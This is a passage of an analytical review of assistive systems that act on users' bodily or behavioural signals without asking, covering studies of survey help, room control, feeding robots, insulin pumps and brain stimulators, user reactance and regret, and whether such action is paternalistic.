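
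## What systems that act on bodily signals have achieved

Few working systems do what the wristband in the running example would. Some infer a need from bodily signals but ask the user before acting. Others act without asking, but respond to chewing or to the user's surroundings instead of sweat. The strongest results come from medical devices, which measure the thing they control or something close to it.

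### Sensing when someone needs help

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, tested whether sweating and mouse movements could show when someone filling in a questionnaire needed help. In earlier survey research, often fewer than 10 per cent of respondents opened optional explanations, so few would have used a help button. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, each with five possible answers. Electrodes on two fingers measured electrodermal activity, and software recorded how often the mouse pointer changed vertical direction, and how often and how long it hovered in one place.

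The first 20 questions were for calibration. Participants rated their mental load, and the software adjusted two simple models to fit each person's ratings. One model estimated load from electrodermal activity and the other from the mouse, and both took account of whether a question was known to be hard. The system used the higher of the two estimates,

$$y=\max(y_{\text{EDA}},\,y_{\text{mouse}}),$$

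and offered help when $y$ exceeded a threshold, which began at 12. After each question, it moved the threshold by the amounts below. A lower threshold meant more offers of help.

| What happened | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help offered | +1 | −4 |
| Help offered and accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Help offered and declined | +4 | +2 |

The system decided only when to offer help. A pop-up then asked participants whether they wanted any. Those who said yes selected the words they wanted explained, a language model explained them, and the participants still chose the answer themselves. Every version in the experiment asked first, and none let participants request help on their own. The study therefore compares times for asking and doesn't test acting without asking.

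Each participant answered 20 questions with each of three versions. The "aligned" version followed the rules in the table, the "misaligned" version reversed every sign, and the "random" version moved the threshold by a random amount within the same range. Participants answered 62 per cent of questions correctly with the aligned version, 55 per cent with the random one and 51 per cent with the misaligned one. The aligned version's gain over the random one was seven percentage points, or about 1.4 questions in 20. Liu and colleagues emphasise a rise from 41 to 62 per cent, which compares the aligned version with the calibration questions. Those questions always came first, so practice, or having any help at all, could explain part of the rise.

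The aligned version also missed fewer of the needs for help that participants reported after each question. The paper's main result is that the share of needs the system missed fell from 50.9 to 22.9 per cent. When Liu and colleagues calculated the share for each person and then averaged these shares, the result was 21 per cent with the aligned version, 44 per cent with the misaligned one and 43 per cent with the random one.

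The misaligned figure had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which is revealing. For shares that average 44 per cent, the largest possible standard deviation is about

$$\sqrt{0.44\times0.56}\approx0.50,$$

and a sample reaches it only if nearly everyone is at 0 or 100 per cent. The misaligned version must therefore have missed either all or none of almost every participant's needs. Its reversed rules explain why. Someone who answered wrongly without help became less likely to receive an offer, while someone who declined help and answered correctly became more likely to receive another. This is positive feedback, like the reversed rule in the NASA experiments. The random version was almost as extreme, with a standard deviation of 47 points.

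The study is therefore good evidence that a sensible feedback rule works better than a backward or random one, but weak evidence that measuring sweat helped, because all three versions used the same sensors and starting models. The aligned version also learned from whether each answer was correct, which an assistant in someone's home usually can't check. Even so, it judged correctly whether a participant needed help only 61 per cent of the time. It offered help on 14 of 20 questions on average, so it would also be useful to compare it with a version that ignored the sensors and offered help every time.

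Thirty of the 32 participants did not find the offers of help disruptive, and 22 favoured help that the system initiated, while three wanted more control over when it appeared. Some came to depend on the help, including one who kept waiting for it when it never came. Liu and colleagues warn that people may start to put off making their own judgements in the hope of getting help.

### Adjusting a room

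*Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a system much closer to the wristband in the running example. The system uses a wrist sensor to decide whether to change a room's lighting, temperature or sound, and runs entirely on a small local device.

Every five minutes, software summarises the sensor's readings and records how reliable they are. One classifier then uses the summary to label the wearer's state as stress, amusement or neutral, a second checks for signs of mental load, and a third estimates whether the wearer is thermally comfortable. The system treats their outputs as evidence that may be wrong.

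It then checks its stored records of the user. A short-term record holds the last five interventions, with the situation and the wearer's bodily response to each. A long-term record holds general patterns, such as that a change of temperature usually helps this person when they are under mental load. For the first two days, the system uses population-wide defaults. It then begins to give weight to the individual's patterns, but it counts a preference as learned only after at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity. New evidence can still overturn a learned preference.

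This rule protects the user from hasty conclusions, but 20 is a small number. Even if all 20 were yes-or-no answers about the same action, the estimate of how often the person wants it could have a margin of error of 22 percentage points. The personal models of thermal comfort described earlier needed 250 to 300 answers. The kind of feedback also matters, because a wearer's heart slowing after the lights dim is evidence that they calmed down, but not that they wanted dimmer lights.

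A small language model decides whether to intervene, wait or abstain. It receives the sensor summary, the classifiers' outputs, the user's history and schedule, and the current conditions in the room. It first assesses this evidence and proposes an action, then checks the proposal against past outcomes, the situation and the user's preferences before deciding. Separate software blocks changes outside safe limits and makes the system abstain when its confidence is too low.

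Mun and colleagues tested their system on simulated users. Their simulator modelled 14 invented people, with bodily responses based partly on the WESAD and SWELL-KW recordings, and determined the correct decision at each of 1,600 test points. Two versions of the system, using different language models, chose correctly 78 and 81 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a controller with fixed rules. But both language models had trained on other examples from the same simulator, so they could have learned how it assigned correct answers. These results don't show that a real person would have welcomed the changes. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated users never reject a change because of their mood, and that the simulator leaves out competing social demands.

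In the simulation, removing the system's memory of the user reduced one version's accuracy in choosing between lighting, temperature and sound from 86 to 61 per cent. The system's average calibration error was 26 to 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for the fixed rules. An error that large would undermine the thresholds for acting and asking described in the previous section. The language models also took between 54 and 83 seconds to reach a decision on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. That delay is acceptable for adjusting room temperature but too long for silencing a ringing phone.

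Other work on buildings has a similar gap between sensing and acting. Lopez, Aoki and colleagues (2020), in *Model for Thermal Comfort and Energy Saving Based on Individual Sensation Estimation*, used vital signs to control air conditioning and improved comfort and energy use, but only in simulation. *Towards Achieving Thermal Comfort through Physiologically Cloud based controlled HVAC System* (2022) proposes choosing one temperature for a shared room by combining the occupants' preferences with data from their bodies.

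*Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) reports a trial in which the researchers' system controlled the temperature in private offices in Indiana, where six people worked from nine to four. The occupants could not override it. The system did not ask permission for each change, but it relied on their answers to repeated questions about their preferences, not on data from wearables.

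### Feeding someone without asking before each bite

A robot that feeds someone who can't use their arms has to judge when they are ready for the next bite. Asking every time quickly becomes tiresome. In *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022), seven of ten people who used a feeding robot while eating with others found its spoken prompts distracting. One said the robot's voice "breaks the flow of the conversation".

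*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prompts with two sensors. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses detects head movements and chewing, and a microphone against the throat detects swallowing and speech. These are mostly behavioural signals. A model uses one second of data at a time to predict the time until the next bite. The robot's arm moves towards the mouth while the predicted time is below a threshold and stops when it rises above it. Users can change the threshold to make the robot more or less assertive.

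Fifteen people without impairments tried the system while straps restricted their movement. They ate both alone and while talking with a researcher, and compared the system with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that fed them every 45 seconds. When they ate alone, all 15 found the timing appropriate with the sensors and with the open-mouth signal, but only eight did with the fixed interval. They felt similarly in control with the sensors and the open-mouth signal, though the sensors took less physical effort. Overall, 13 of the 15 ranked the sensor version first.

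The model itself was not very accurate. Its predictions of waiting time for people outside the training data were off by 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for always guessing the average. At the standard setting, 67 per cent of its decisions to move or stop matched those of people who controlled the robot themselves. A robot that always moved would have matched them 40 per cent of the time, so one that never moved would have matched them about 60 per cent.

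People were probably satisfied despite this because the robot kept checking whether it should move. If it started too early, it could stop as soon as the person chewed or spoke. The researchers had also let participants practise and see that speaking, chewing and large head movements would pause the arm. People who know this can turn their head on purpose to stop the robot, using the behavioural cue as a command.

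Padmanabha and colleagues then tested the system in the homes of two people with motor impairments. A man with a spinal cord injury chose the least assertive setting, and a woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive. When eating alone, both gave the highest possible rating for feeling in control. They did not try the other methods in this study, so their ratings can't show which method they would prefer. Their opposite choices suggest that no single setting would have suited both of them.

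In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) examined what participants said about this robot and a second one, CRAFTT. CRAFTT tracks facial expressions, head movements and gaze with a camera, and adjusts how fast the arm approaches and how far from the mouth it stops. Twenty-six people without impairments had compared it with a version that did not adapt. Gupta and colleagues call both designs "implicit control" because the robot acts autonomously but adjusts its behaviour to natural cues.

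Users felt in control mainly when the robot visibly responded to them. Of the 15 comments about each robot's responsiveness, 11 for the first robot and 13 for CRAFTT linked responsiveness to a feeling of control. "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions," said one CRAFTT user. Users also valued a robot that stayed still during conversation. They liked that CRAFTT adapted to their individual preferences. For example, one was pleased that it had become faster, and another that it had become slower.

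The feeling was easily lost. When the first robot failed to detect that someone was still chewing, that person had to watch it more closely, which brought back some of the effort the robot was meant to remove. Some people felt they had to sit "unnaturally still" to make it advance. A few preferred to open their mouths because this gave them a clear way to control the robot. Some CRAFTT participants preferred the version that did not adapt because it was more consistent. *Do it my way!* (2023), a separate feeding study of 17 people, found that participants trusted the robot more and felt more comfortable with it when they had more control.

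Gupta and colleagues' analysis is limited because a single person coded the comments for each study and some of the researchers had helped build the robots. They also define sense of control as perceiving that one's behaviour influences the robot, which is different from being able to stop it reliably. A robot that puts a fork in someone's mouth therefore seems to need an explicit safety override, which they say designers can combine with implicit control.

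### Suggestions from smart glasses

In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that offers information before the user asks for it. For example, it can show when the next bus will arrive as the wearer approaches a bus stop. It infers what the user needs from video, sound, movement and location, not from physiological signals.

Twenty people recorded a total of 92 hours of daily life and marked the moments when they would have wanted help. ProAgent identified these moments more accurately than the other assistants it was compared with. The participants then rated the help that each assistant had generated from their recordings. For ProAgent, 75 per cent considered the content useful, 75 per cent said it was not intrusive and the rest were neutral, and 85 per cent said they would be willing to use ProAgent in daily life. But they were rating help for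 situations that had already passed, and a message that seems harmless in a review session might be irritating in the middle of a conversation.

Some participants complained that ProAgent's competitors asked whether they needed help instead of giving them useful information. "Do you need help?" is a particularly unhelpful kind of question because it interrupts users but leaves them to work out what help is available. Showing a bus time, for example, takes no more attention than the question, and users can ignore it.

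A more specific question can work well. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset assistant that suggests a specific action, such as translating a menu, and lets the user accept with a nod, a hand gesture or a word. Ten Google employees compared it with an assistant that waited for spoken commands. Exchanges took longer with the suggestions (28.5 seconds compared with 16.4), but participants preferred them and rated their mental demand at 21 out of 100, compared with 65 for the spoken commands. The study was small and had no version that acted without confirmation, but it suggests that how much a question burdens the user depends heavily on how the assistant asks it. If the wristband's wearer could answer "Dim the lights?" with a nod, the assistant would have less reason to act without asking.

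### Insulin pumps and brain stimulators

Automated insulin delivery is the most successful example of a machine that acts on the body's signals without asking the user each time. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they must take it to keep their blood glucose from rising too high, but too much can make glucose fall dangerously low. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the insulin dose.

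Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 112 people to an automated closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor without closed-loop control. The share of time that glucose stayed within the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the closed-loop group and remained at 59 per cent in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Unlike the tests of room control, this was a randomized trial in which real people lived with the system for months.

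Users still entered meals into the pump, because insulin takes time to work and a glucose sensor detects a meal only after glucose has begun to rise. The pump automatically made the many small adjustments between meals.

People who use these systems often describe relief at having less to control. In *Closing the loop overnight at home setting*, Barnard, Wysocki and colleagues (2014) interviewed adolescents who had used automated insulin delivery overnight, along with their parents. The families described peace of mind and "time off" from the demands of diabetes, but they also complained about alarms, calibrating the sensor and the size of the devices.

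Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. Conventional stimulators keep the pulses' strength constant until someone changes it, even though symptoms vary during the day as medication takes effect and wears off. An adaptive stimulator records brain activity that varies with the symptoms and adjusts the pulses automatically.

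In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) gave four men both adaptive and conventional stimulation in a blinded, randomized trial. Their movement symptoms and quality of life were better with adaptive stimulation, even though clinicians had already optimised the conventional settings. Four patients are too few to show how well the treatment works in general. In *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial and found long-term adaptive stimulation tolerable, effective and safe. That trial was not randomized, and its participants were already stable on conventional stimulation.

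Patients may feel differently about control when a device is meant to change their mood. Klein, Goering and colleagues (2016), in *Brain-computer interface-based control of closed-loop brain stimulation*, spoke to people who had received conventional stimulation in trials for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Two of the four main themes in their discussions of future self-adjusting devices were control over the device and whether they would still be their authentic selves. People with Parkinson's disease can usually say they want less tremor, but it is harder to specify in advance how sad someone should be after bad news. A device that reduced all sadness could remove feelings the person considers appropriate.

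These devices can work without asking each time because the sensor measures the target or something close to it, and because patient and clinician have agreed on the goal beforehand. An insulin pump, for example, is meant to control glucose, which its sensor tracks. Someone whose glucose is rising out of range almost always wants it to come down, so $P(\text{want}\mid\text{state})$ in the earlier formula is close to 1. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the body, and engineers can reduce it with better sensors and predictions.

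The third feature is the number of decisions. A system that reconsiders the insulin dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, including while the user is asleep. If it asked the user about each one, answering would be worse than managing the pump by hand. The answers would also add little, because most people can't feel whether they need slightly more insulin.

### How the cases compare

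The table compares the systems by how directly they measure what they are meant to control, how easily someone can undo a mistake, and what the user agreed to in advance.

| System | Signal and target | Undoing a mistake | Prior agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey help (Liu and colleagues) | Indirect: sweating and hesitation suggest confusion | Easy: decline the offer | To receive occasional offers; each explanation needs a yes |
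| Room control (Mun and colleagues) | Indirect for stress, closer for temperature | Usually easy | None tested, because the users were simulated |
| Feeding robot (Padmanabha and colleagues) | Fairly direct: chewing and talking show that someone isn't ready | Easy while the arm can still stop | To be fed; at home, also how assertive the robot should be |
| Smart glasses (Yang and colleagues) | Indirect: surroundings suggest what would be useful | Easy: ignore the message | Participants rated the help afterwards |
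| Insulin pump | Direct: glucose | Hard: insulin keeps working for hours | A target range and limits |
| Adaptive brain stimulator | Fairly direct: brain activity that varies with symptoms | Often easy: change the strength | Surgery, a treatment goal and limits |
| Wristband, lights | Indirect: sweat and heart rate | Easy | None yet |
| Wristband, phone call | Indirect: sweat and heart rate | Hard | None yet |

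A system can be acceptable even if its actions are hard to reverse. Nobody can take back insulin once a pump has delivered it, and a large overdose can kill. The pump is acceptable because it measures its target directly, gives most of its insulin in small doses and can adjust the next dose within minutes, and works towards a goal its user has chosen. The feeding robot can use a much less accurate model because its user can interrupt almost every movement.

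Dimming the lights has only one of these advantages, that the wearer can easily undo it, and declining a call has none. Prior agreement could help more than a better stress detector. If the wearer tells the assistant to silence work calls after nine in the evening, the assistant has a clear goal and can check both conditions exactly. It also no longer needs the wristband, because the phone shows the time and who is calling.

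## How people respond when a system acts unasked

When a system acts unasked, people may become reluctant to use it, feel less in control, override the action or regret having allowed it. Suppose that the assistant declines a call one evening and leaves a note about it on the phone. The wearer may turn the feature off for good, keep it but resent having had no say, or call back at once. They may also do nothing, then learn the next day that their sister had been trying to reach them and wish they had never let the assistant handle calls. Studies often treat one of these responses as evidence of another, but a person can feel overruled without correcting anything, or correct an action without minding that it happened.

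Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to reassert a freedom after feeling that someone has taken it away. *Don't touch that dial* (Heatherly, Baker and Canfield, 2023) gives the example of someone who is looking forward to a quiet evening at home, hears that a sibling may take the family car, and suddenly wants to go for a drive. Similarly, if an assistant dimmed the lights unasked, the wearer might turn them back up even if dim light suited them. An assistant that took this override as evidence about lighting would wrongly infer that the wearer prefers brighter light.

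People can also feel less in control without feeling reactance. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, participants felt less autonomy in a thermostat scenario but reported no reactance, perhaps because they were unsure what the ideal decision was. In a social media feed scenario, participants reported both less autonomy and reactance, and some called the feed invasive or restrictive.

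### Who is willing to hand over a decision

People's willingness to let a system decide depends heavily on how often it would otherwise ask them. In *Decide Yourself or Delegate*, Marky, Stöver and colleagues (2024) described three imaginary privacy assistants to 1,126 people. When a device such as a smart TV requested permission to collect data, one assistant would ask the user every time, another would recommend an answer, and the third would decide by itself. Before considering any particular situation, 58 per cent of participants ranked the assistant that decides by itself last, and about 23 per cent ranked it first. The most common objection was that people wanted to make conscious decisions.

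Participants then ranked the assistants again in 18 situations. With five requests a day, all three were about equally popular. At 25 requests a day, 49 per cent ranked the fully autonomous assistant first, and at 100 requests, 61 per cent did. Nearly four in ten still ranked another assistant first at 100 requests, although according to the paper's abstract, people "exclusively preferred" full autonomy once requests came more than once an hour.

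A wearer who had to answer 50 questions a day might prefer an assistant that acts without asking. But a wristband's assistant can ask less often by waiting for stronger evidence, unlike a privacy assistant, which cannot control how many devices request data. The number of requests also changed what people wanted. They would have allowed 46 per cent of data collection at five requests a day but only 37 per cent at 100, so an assistant that learned from their answers in a week with few requests could misjudge their preferences in a week with many.

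How people respond also depends on the stakes of the task. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 people to imagine four household robots. One was fully autonomous and could start tasks without a command, and one performed tasks the user had taught it. A professional operated the third remotely, and the user operated the fourth. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred one of the two robots that acted by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly preferred to operate the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

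Risk did not explain every ranking. When the task was to play a board game with their sick mother while they were away, some participants preferred a human-controlled robot because they thought she would feel less lonely. A phone call also connects two people, so someone might object to an assistant that declines their sister's calls even if it always declined the right ones.

These preferences came from imagined situations in which a mistake had no consequences. *Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015) tested a working system in people's homes, with some money at stake. The software could switch a household's electricity tariff every day, based on a forecast of the next day's use. The tariffs were fictional, but the researchers deducted the daily cost of each household's real electricity use from a budget, and participants received whatever remained at the end as a shopping voucher.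 Ten people used the system for two weeks with a budget of £30, and another 12 used an improved version for six weeks with a budget of £80.

Participants could choose between three settings. In the first, the system suggested a switch by text message and waited for a "yes". In the second, it switched and sent a text about it. In the third, it switched without sending a text. Everyone started with the first setting. Five people in the shorter study and four in the longer one moved to the second, and nobody chose the third. One participant who chose the second setting said that with the texts, "I know and I feel in control actually".

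This is better evidence about silent action than about automation in general. If the nine people who changed their setting had chosen between the two automatic ones at random, the chance of all nine choosing the one with texts would have been 1 in 512. The other 13 kept the starting setting, some because they liked to be in control, but others may never have bothered to change it. The researchers also recruited through personal contacts, and most participants were well educated.

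Having the final say did not get people the cheapest tariff more often. In the longer study, the system predicted the cheapest tariff correctly 65 per cent of the time, while households used the cheapest tariff 61 per cent of the time. People may value control for reasons other than better results, and a designer who counts only correct decisions would miss those reasons.

### What makes an action feel like an imposition

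Heatherly and her co-authors tested how a system's messages affect reactance. They asked 500 people online to imagine a smart thermostat from their utility company. Participants gave their preferred temperature range for a cold winter day, then read a notification about a new setting, which was either in the middle of their range or two degrees Fahrenheit below it. The notification used the word "might", "has", "will" or "must", and some versions added the current weather.

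"Must" provoked more negative thoughts, more anger and a stronger sense of threatened freedom than the other three words. Average anger, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.0 with "must" and between 1.4 and 1.6 with the others, so most people were not very angry in any version. The comparison between "might" and "has" is the most relevant to unrequested action, because it contrasts a possible change with one that has already happened. Reactance did not differ significantly between those two words. However, no participant's room actually got colder, and people might respond differently to a change they can feel.

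The wording also had no significant effect on whether people said they would accept the new temperature. If the researchers had measured only anger, they might have concluded that "must" leads to more overrides. The temperature itself mattered more. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was about 3.7 for settings within the person's range. For settings below it, acceptance fell to 2.8 without the weather information but only to 3.5 with it.

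Heatherly and colleagues conclude that explaining a change makes people more willing to accept it. But their explanation only gave the outdoor temperature (50°F), humidity and wind speed. Weather that mild doesn't obviously justify making a house colder than its occupants like. People may have accepted the change because the information looked like a reason. If so, a system could win acceptance for a bad decision the same way. A fairer test would compare a good reason with an irrelevant one.

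Explanations also helped in an experiment with a working shopping assistant. *When Interfaces "Act for You"* (2026) analysed data from 72 people who used a chat assistant in a mock online shop. In some tasks, the assistant only recommended products, coupons and delivery options. In others, it put items in the cart and chose the options itself, and participants could undo or edit everything it did. About half the participants saw short statements of what the assistant was doing, while the others also saw a preview of each action and a brief reason. Researchers have often suggested that such assistants threaten people's autonomy, but Frank and Otterbring (2023), who ran five experiments on this with 1,981 people, noted that several earlier studies had proposed the idea without testing it.

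With the short statements, people trusted the assistant 0.35 points less on a five-point scale when it acted than when it recommended. They also felt 0.61 points less in control and 0.75 points more uneasy. With the preview and reason, the model's coefficients imply that people trusted the assistant about 0.6 points more when it acted than when it recommended, and felt about equally in control either way. The preview and reason also reduced unease, but people were still more uneasy when the assistant acted. Apparently, they could understand and trust what the assistant was doing and still be uncomfortable with it acting for them.

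The precise figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports an average of 5.18 for how transparent people found the assistant, which is impossible on the five-point scale it describes. The assistant also saved people only about 26 seconds per task, and nobody paid for anything.

A system may feel less like an imposition when the user has set its rules. Yang, Patel and colleagues asked their participants how much control, responsibility and freedom they would feel with each robot, and combined the answers into a score for sense of agency. For participants who did not say they trusted third parties, their statistical model is

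$$\text{agency}=3.37-0.87A-2.00T+0.98AT,$$

where $A$ is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is 1 if a third party, such as the manufacturer or a remote operator, programs or controls it. This gives the following scores:

| | User in charge | Third party in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts by itself | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Someone operates the robot | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When a third party was in charge, whether the robot acted by itself made almost no difference to users' sense of agency. Users kept much more of that sense with a robot they had taught than with one the manufacturer had programmed, although both acted autonomously.

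The study cannot show that setting the rules made the difference. Its description of the user-taught robot also mentioned that the user could take over with a controller, while the description of the fully autonomous robot did not. The autonomous robot could also decide for itself that a task needed doing. People may therefore have valued the controller or disliked the robot's initiative.

The tariff study offers some support from real use. A participant who mostly left the system on automatic still described its benefits in terms of what she could do, such as changing the tariff and predicting the next day's use. A wearer who has told the assistant to silence work calls after nine may feel similarly in charge when it does so without asking. They may feel less in charge if the assistant inferred the rule from their sweat, even if it silences the same calls.

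### When people override a system and when they let mistakes pass

In the shopping experiment, the odds that a participant reversed at least one of the assistant's choices were three times as high when the assistant acted as when it recommended (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 6.9). Some of this increase may come from how the researchers counted overrides. A shopper who disagreed with a recommendation could ignore it, which left nothing to reverse, but had to remove a product that the assistant had already put in the cart. People may therefore have disagreed equally often in both conditions, because the count missed those who ignored a recommendation.

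The preview and reason raised trust but did not significantly reduce overrides. People also looked at the updated cart or controls about a third of a second sooner. The paper suggests that some overrides are a healthy form of supervision, in which people accept the help and adjust the result. If so, designers should not treat a low override rate as a goal in itself.

A mistaken action does not always annoy people. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (2020), Chiang, Chou and colleagues had 20 people aged 20 to 33 act out scenes in a laboratory that looked like a living room. The researchers told each participant which appliance to want, such as the light after waking up. A hidden operator then turned on an appliance, sometimes the wrong one and sometimes too early or too late. Some scenes included a notification with the system's supposed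 confidence, such as 20 per cent or "high".

Participants often tolerated a wrong action if they could see a sensible reason for it. One had wanted the air conditioner but got the television, and didn't count this as a misjudgement because he might have turned it on next. Another excused a mistake because the two remote controls lay side by side. Participants forgave mistakes more easily when the system had expressed low confidence rather than high, but low confidence also led some to dismiss correct actions as luck.

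An overconfident assistant would therefore act too often and make the kind of mistake that people forgive least. Mistakes are also harder to explain when the evidence comes from the body. Anyone can see how a system might confuse two remote controls, but few wearers could say why their skin conductance rose at a particular moment.

Small differences in effort changed how people felt about undoing an action. One participant complained about having to walk over to an appliance to turn it off, while another didn't mind because he was already heading towards the switch. Participants wanted the system to ask before doing anything dangerous, such as turning on the gas. Most wanted it to ask when its confidence was low and act when it was high, which resembles Horvitz's thresholds. But a few found any action without permission disrespectful or assertive, however likely it was to be right.

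Participants may not have stayed patient for long at home. Of the 11 who mentioned how fast such a system should learn, nine expected it to have learned their routines within a week. The personal models of thermal comfort described earlier needed at least 250 answers, which would take about three weeks at 12 answers a day. Chiang and colleagues also had participants act out mistakes that had no consequences for them, in a room that was not theirs.

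Alan and colleagues summarise two longer-term field studies of the Nest, a thermostat that learns its users' habits. The first, of 23 people, found that the thermostat's poor decisions frustrated users and could lead them to abandon it. The follow-up found that people interacted with it less and less, and so missed chances to save energy. Some also overestimated what it had learned about when they were at home. According to Heatherly and colleagues, uncertainty about what the thermostat was doing contributed to disuse.

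A falling number of corrections can therefore mean that the system has improved, that its users have given up, or that they wrongly believe it is still learning. Regular messages may help keep people involved. In the longer tariff study, visits to the website dropped sharply after the first week, but participants still visited it or replied to a text at least once every two and a half days on average. They could have switched from daily to weekly reports, but none did. However, they may also have stayed involved because they had a voucher to protect, which most thermostat owners do not.

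### Regret after real consequences

None of these studies directly measured regret, the later judgement that another choice would have been better, and none used a bodily signal to trigger an action without asking the user. The survey-help trial described earlier used bodily signals, but its system asked before giving help. The table shows what the main studies measured instead.

| Study | At stake for participants | Willingness to delegate | Felt control or reactance | Override |
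|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marky and colleagues | Nothing: imagined assistants | Yes | In comments | No |
| Yang, Patel and colleagues | Nothing: imagined robots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heatherly and colleagues | Nothing: imagined thermostat | No | Yes | Stated intention only |
| Chiang and colleagues | Little: staged living room | In interviews | In interviews | Intentions, in interviews |
| *When Interfaces “Act for You”* | Little: no payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
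| Alan and colleagues | Value of a voucher | Yes, from the settings people chose | In interviews | Partly: manual changes |

The interviews in the tariff study come closest to recording regret. When participants discussed the system's mistakes, they mostly blamed themselves. One said it was "always my fault" and that he felt annoyed with himself. Another had rejected a suggestion, lost money, and "learnt that I should trust the system". He seems to have regretted keeping control, and interview questions about only the system's actions would miss that kind of regret.

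Alan and colleagues argue that people felt responsible because they could change the system's level of autonomy at any time. The forecasts may also have led users to blame themselves. The system assumed that tomorrow's electricity use would match yesterday's, and users could correct this if they planned to do the laundry or expected guests, so they could trace many mistakes to something they had not told it. A wearer has no similar way to correct a stress estimate in advance, so they may be quicker to blame the assistant.

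In *Artificial intelligence and the new forms of interaction*, Pizzi, Scarpi and Pantano studied how 400 people responded to digital shopping assistants that started either automatically or at the user's request. Assistants that did not look human provoked more reactance, which affected how difficult people found it to choose and, through that, how certain they were about their choice. This certainty is a poor substitute for a later judgement, because someone can be certain when they buy a product and regret it a week later.

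A study of regret would have to separate regret about an action from regret about delegating the decision. The wearer may regret one declined call but still be glad to have the assistant, or approve of every action but still wish they had made the decisions themselves. Researchers could ask about both, and should also ask whether the action was reasonable given the information the assistant had, because people may judge a sensible decision harshly after bad luck. For example, a wearer would regret missing a call from the hospital that looked like a sales call, whether they or the assistant had declined it.

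For the same reason, the study would need a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wearers regret eight of every 100 calls the assistant declines without asking, and six of every 100 calls they decline themselves after it asks. Acting without asking would then account for only two of the eight. To make the comparison fair, the assistant could choose at random whether to act or ask among calls for which its estimate of the wearer's preference is the same. Researchers would also have to count calls that wearers regret answering, because an assistant that asks too often or does nothing can cause regret too.

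People cannot regret an action they never notice. If the wearer discovers only one in ten unwanted refusals, as in the earlier example, a questionnaire at the end of the week could detect regret about at most a tenth of them. Researchers would get a more complete answer by showing the wearer a list of everything the assistant did, but this could cause regret the wearer would not otherwise have felt.

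The study should last until the novelty has worn off. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 34 people who worked through scenarios with an assistant reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted to them over several sessions. In the Nest studies, users became less involved over a longer period, so early ratings could be too high or too low. Volunteers would probably also be more open to automation than most people. Some would still switch the assistant off after a bad experience. Researchers would need to keep questioning them, because those who leave are probably the most likely to regret having delegated.

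## Whether acting without asking respects autonomy

A wearer might never regret anything the assistant did and still object that it didn't ask them. Their complaint would be about autonomy, which Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, understand as using one's capacity to make and carry out decisions that fit one's own values, beliefs and preferences. An assistant can help carry out decisions while also making them in the wearer's place. If it declines a call the wearer did not want, the outcome is one they would have liked, but the assistant made the decision.

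### Whether it is paternalism

Critics often call such systems paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that people may interfere with someone's liberty only in self-protection. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Paternalism*, says that someone acts paternalistically if they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise advance the person's interests or values.

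An assistant that silently declines a call acts without the wearer's consent, even if the wearer would have agreed, because someone who doesn't know what is happening can neither consent nor refuse. It is less clear when an assistant interferes with liberty. Declining a call takes away the wearer's chance to answer, and if the assistant leaves no note, it also withholds information the wearer has a right to. Dimming the lights takes away very little, because the switch still works. Dworkin finds this condition the hardest to define, and leaves open whether a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a possibly suicidal husband has limited his liberty.

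The last condition concerns reasons, and the reasons behind an assistant's behaviour are those of its designers. If a company dims the lights to keep customers subscribed, it isn't being paternalistic, though the customers may have more to complain about. Designers who do mean to help could have any of three aims:

| The assistant acts on | Lights | Call from the wearer's sister |
|---|---|---|
| What the wearer wants | They would like dimmer light | They don't want to talk |
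| What is good for them | They want to go on reading, but need sleep | They want to answer, but the stress is bad for their heart |
| What they would want on reflection | They want to go on reading, but often wish they had gone to bed earlier | They want to answer, but wish they would stop quarrelling with her when tired |

Declining the call to protect the wearer's heart, when they want to answer, is plainly paternalism. Declining it because of what they would want on reflection is also paternalism, though milder. For Dworkin, a weak paternalist would interfere only when someone has chosen means likely to defeat their own ends, such as not wearing a seat belt when they prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also override ends they consider mistaken. A weak paternalist could decline the sister's call if the wearer's own aim was to stay on good terms with her. But the assistant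 would have to know about that aim, and it can't learn this from a pulse reading taken while the phone rings.

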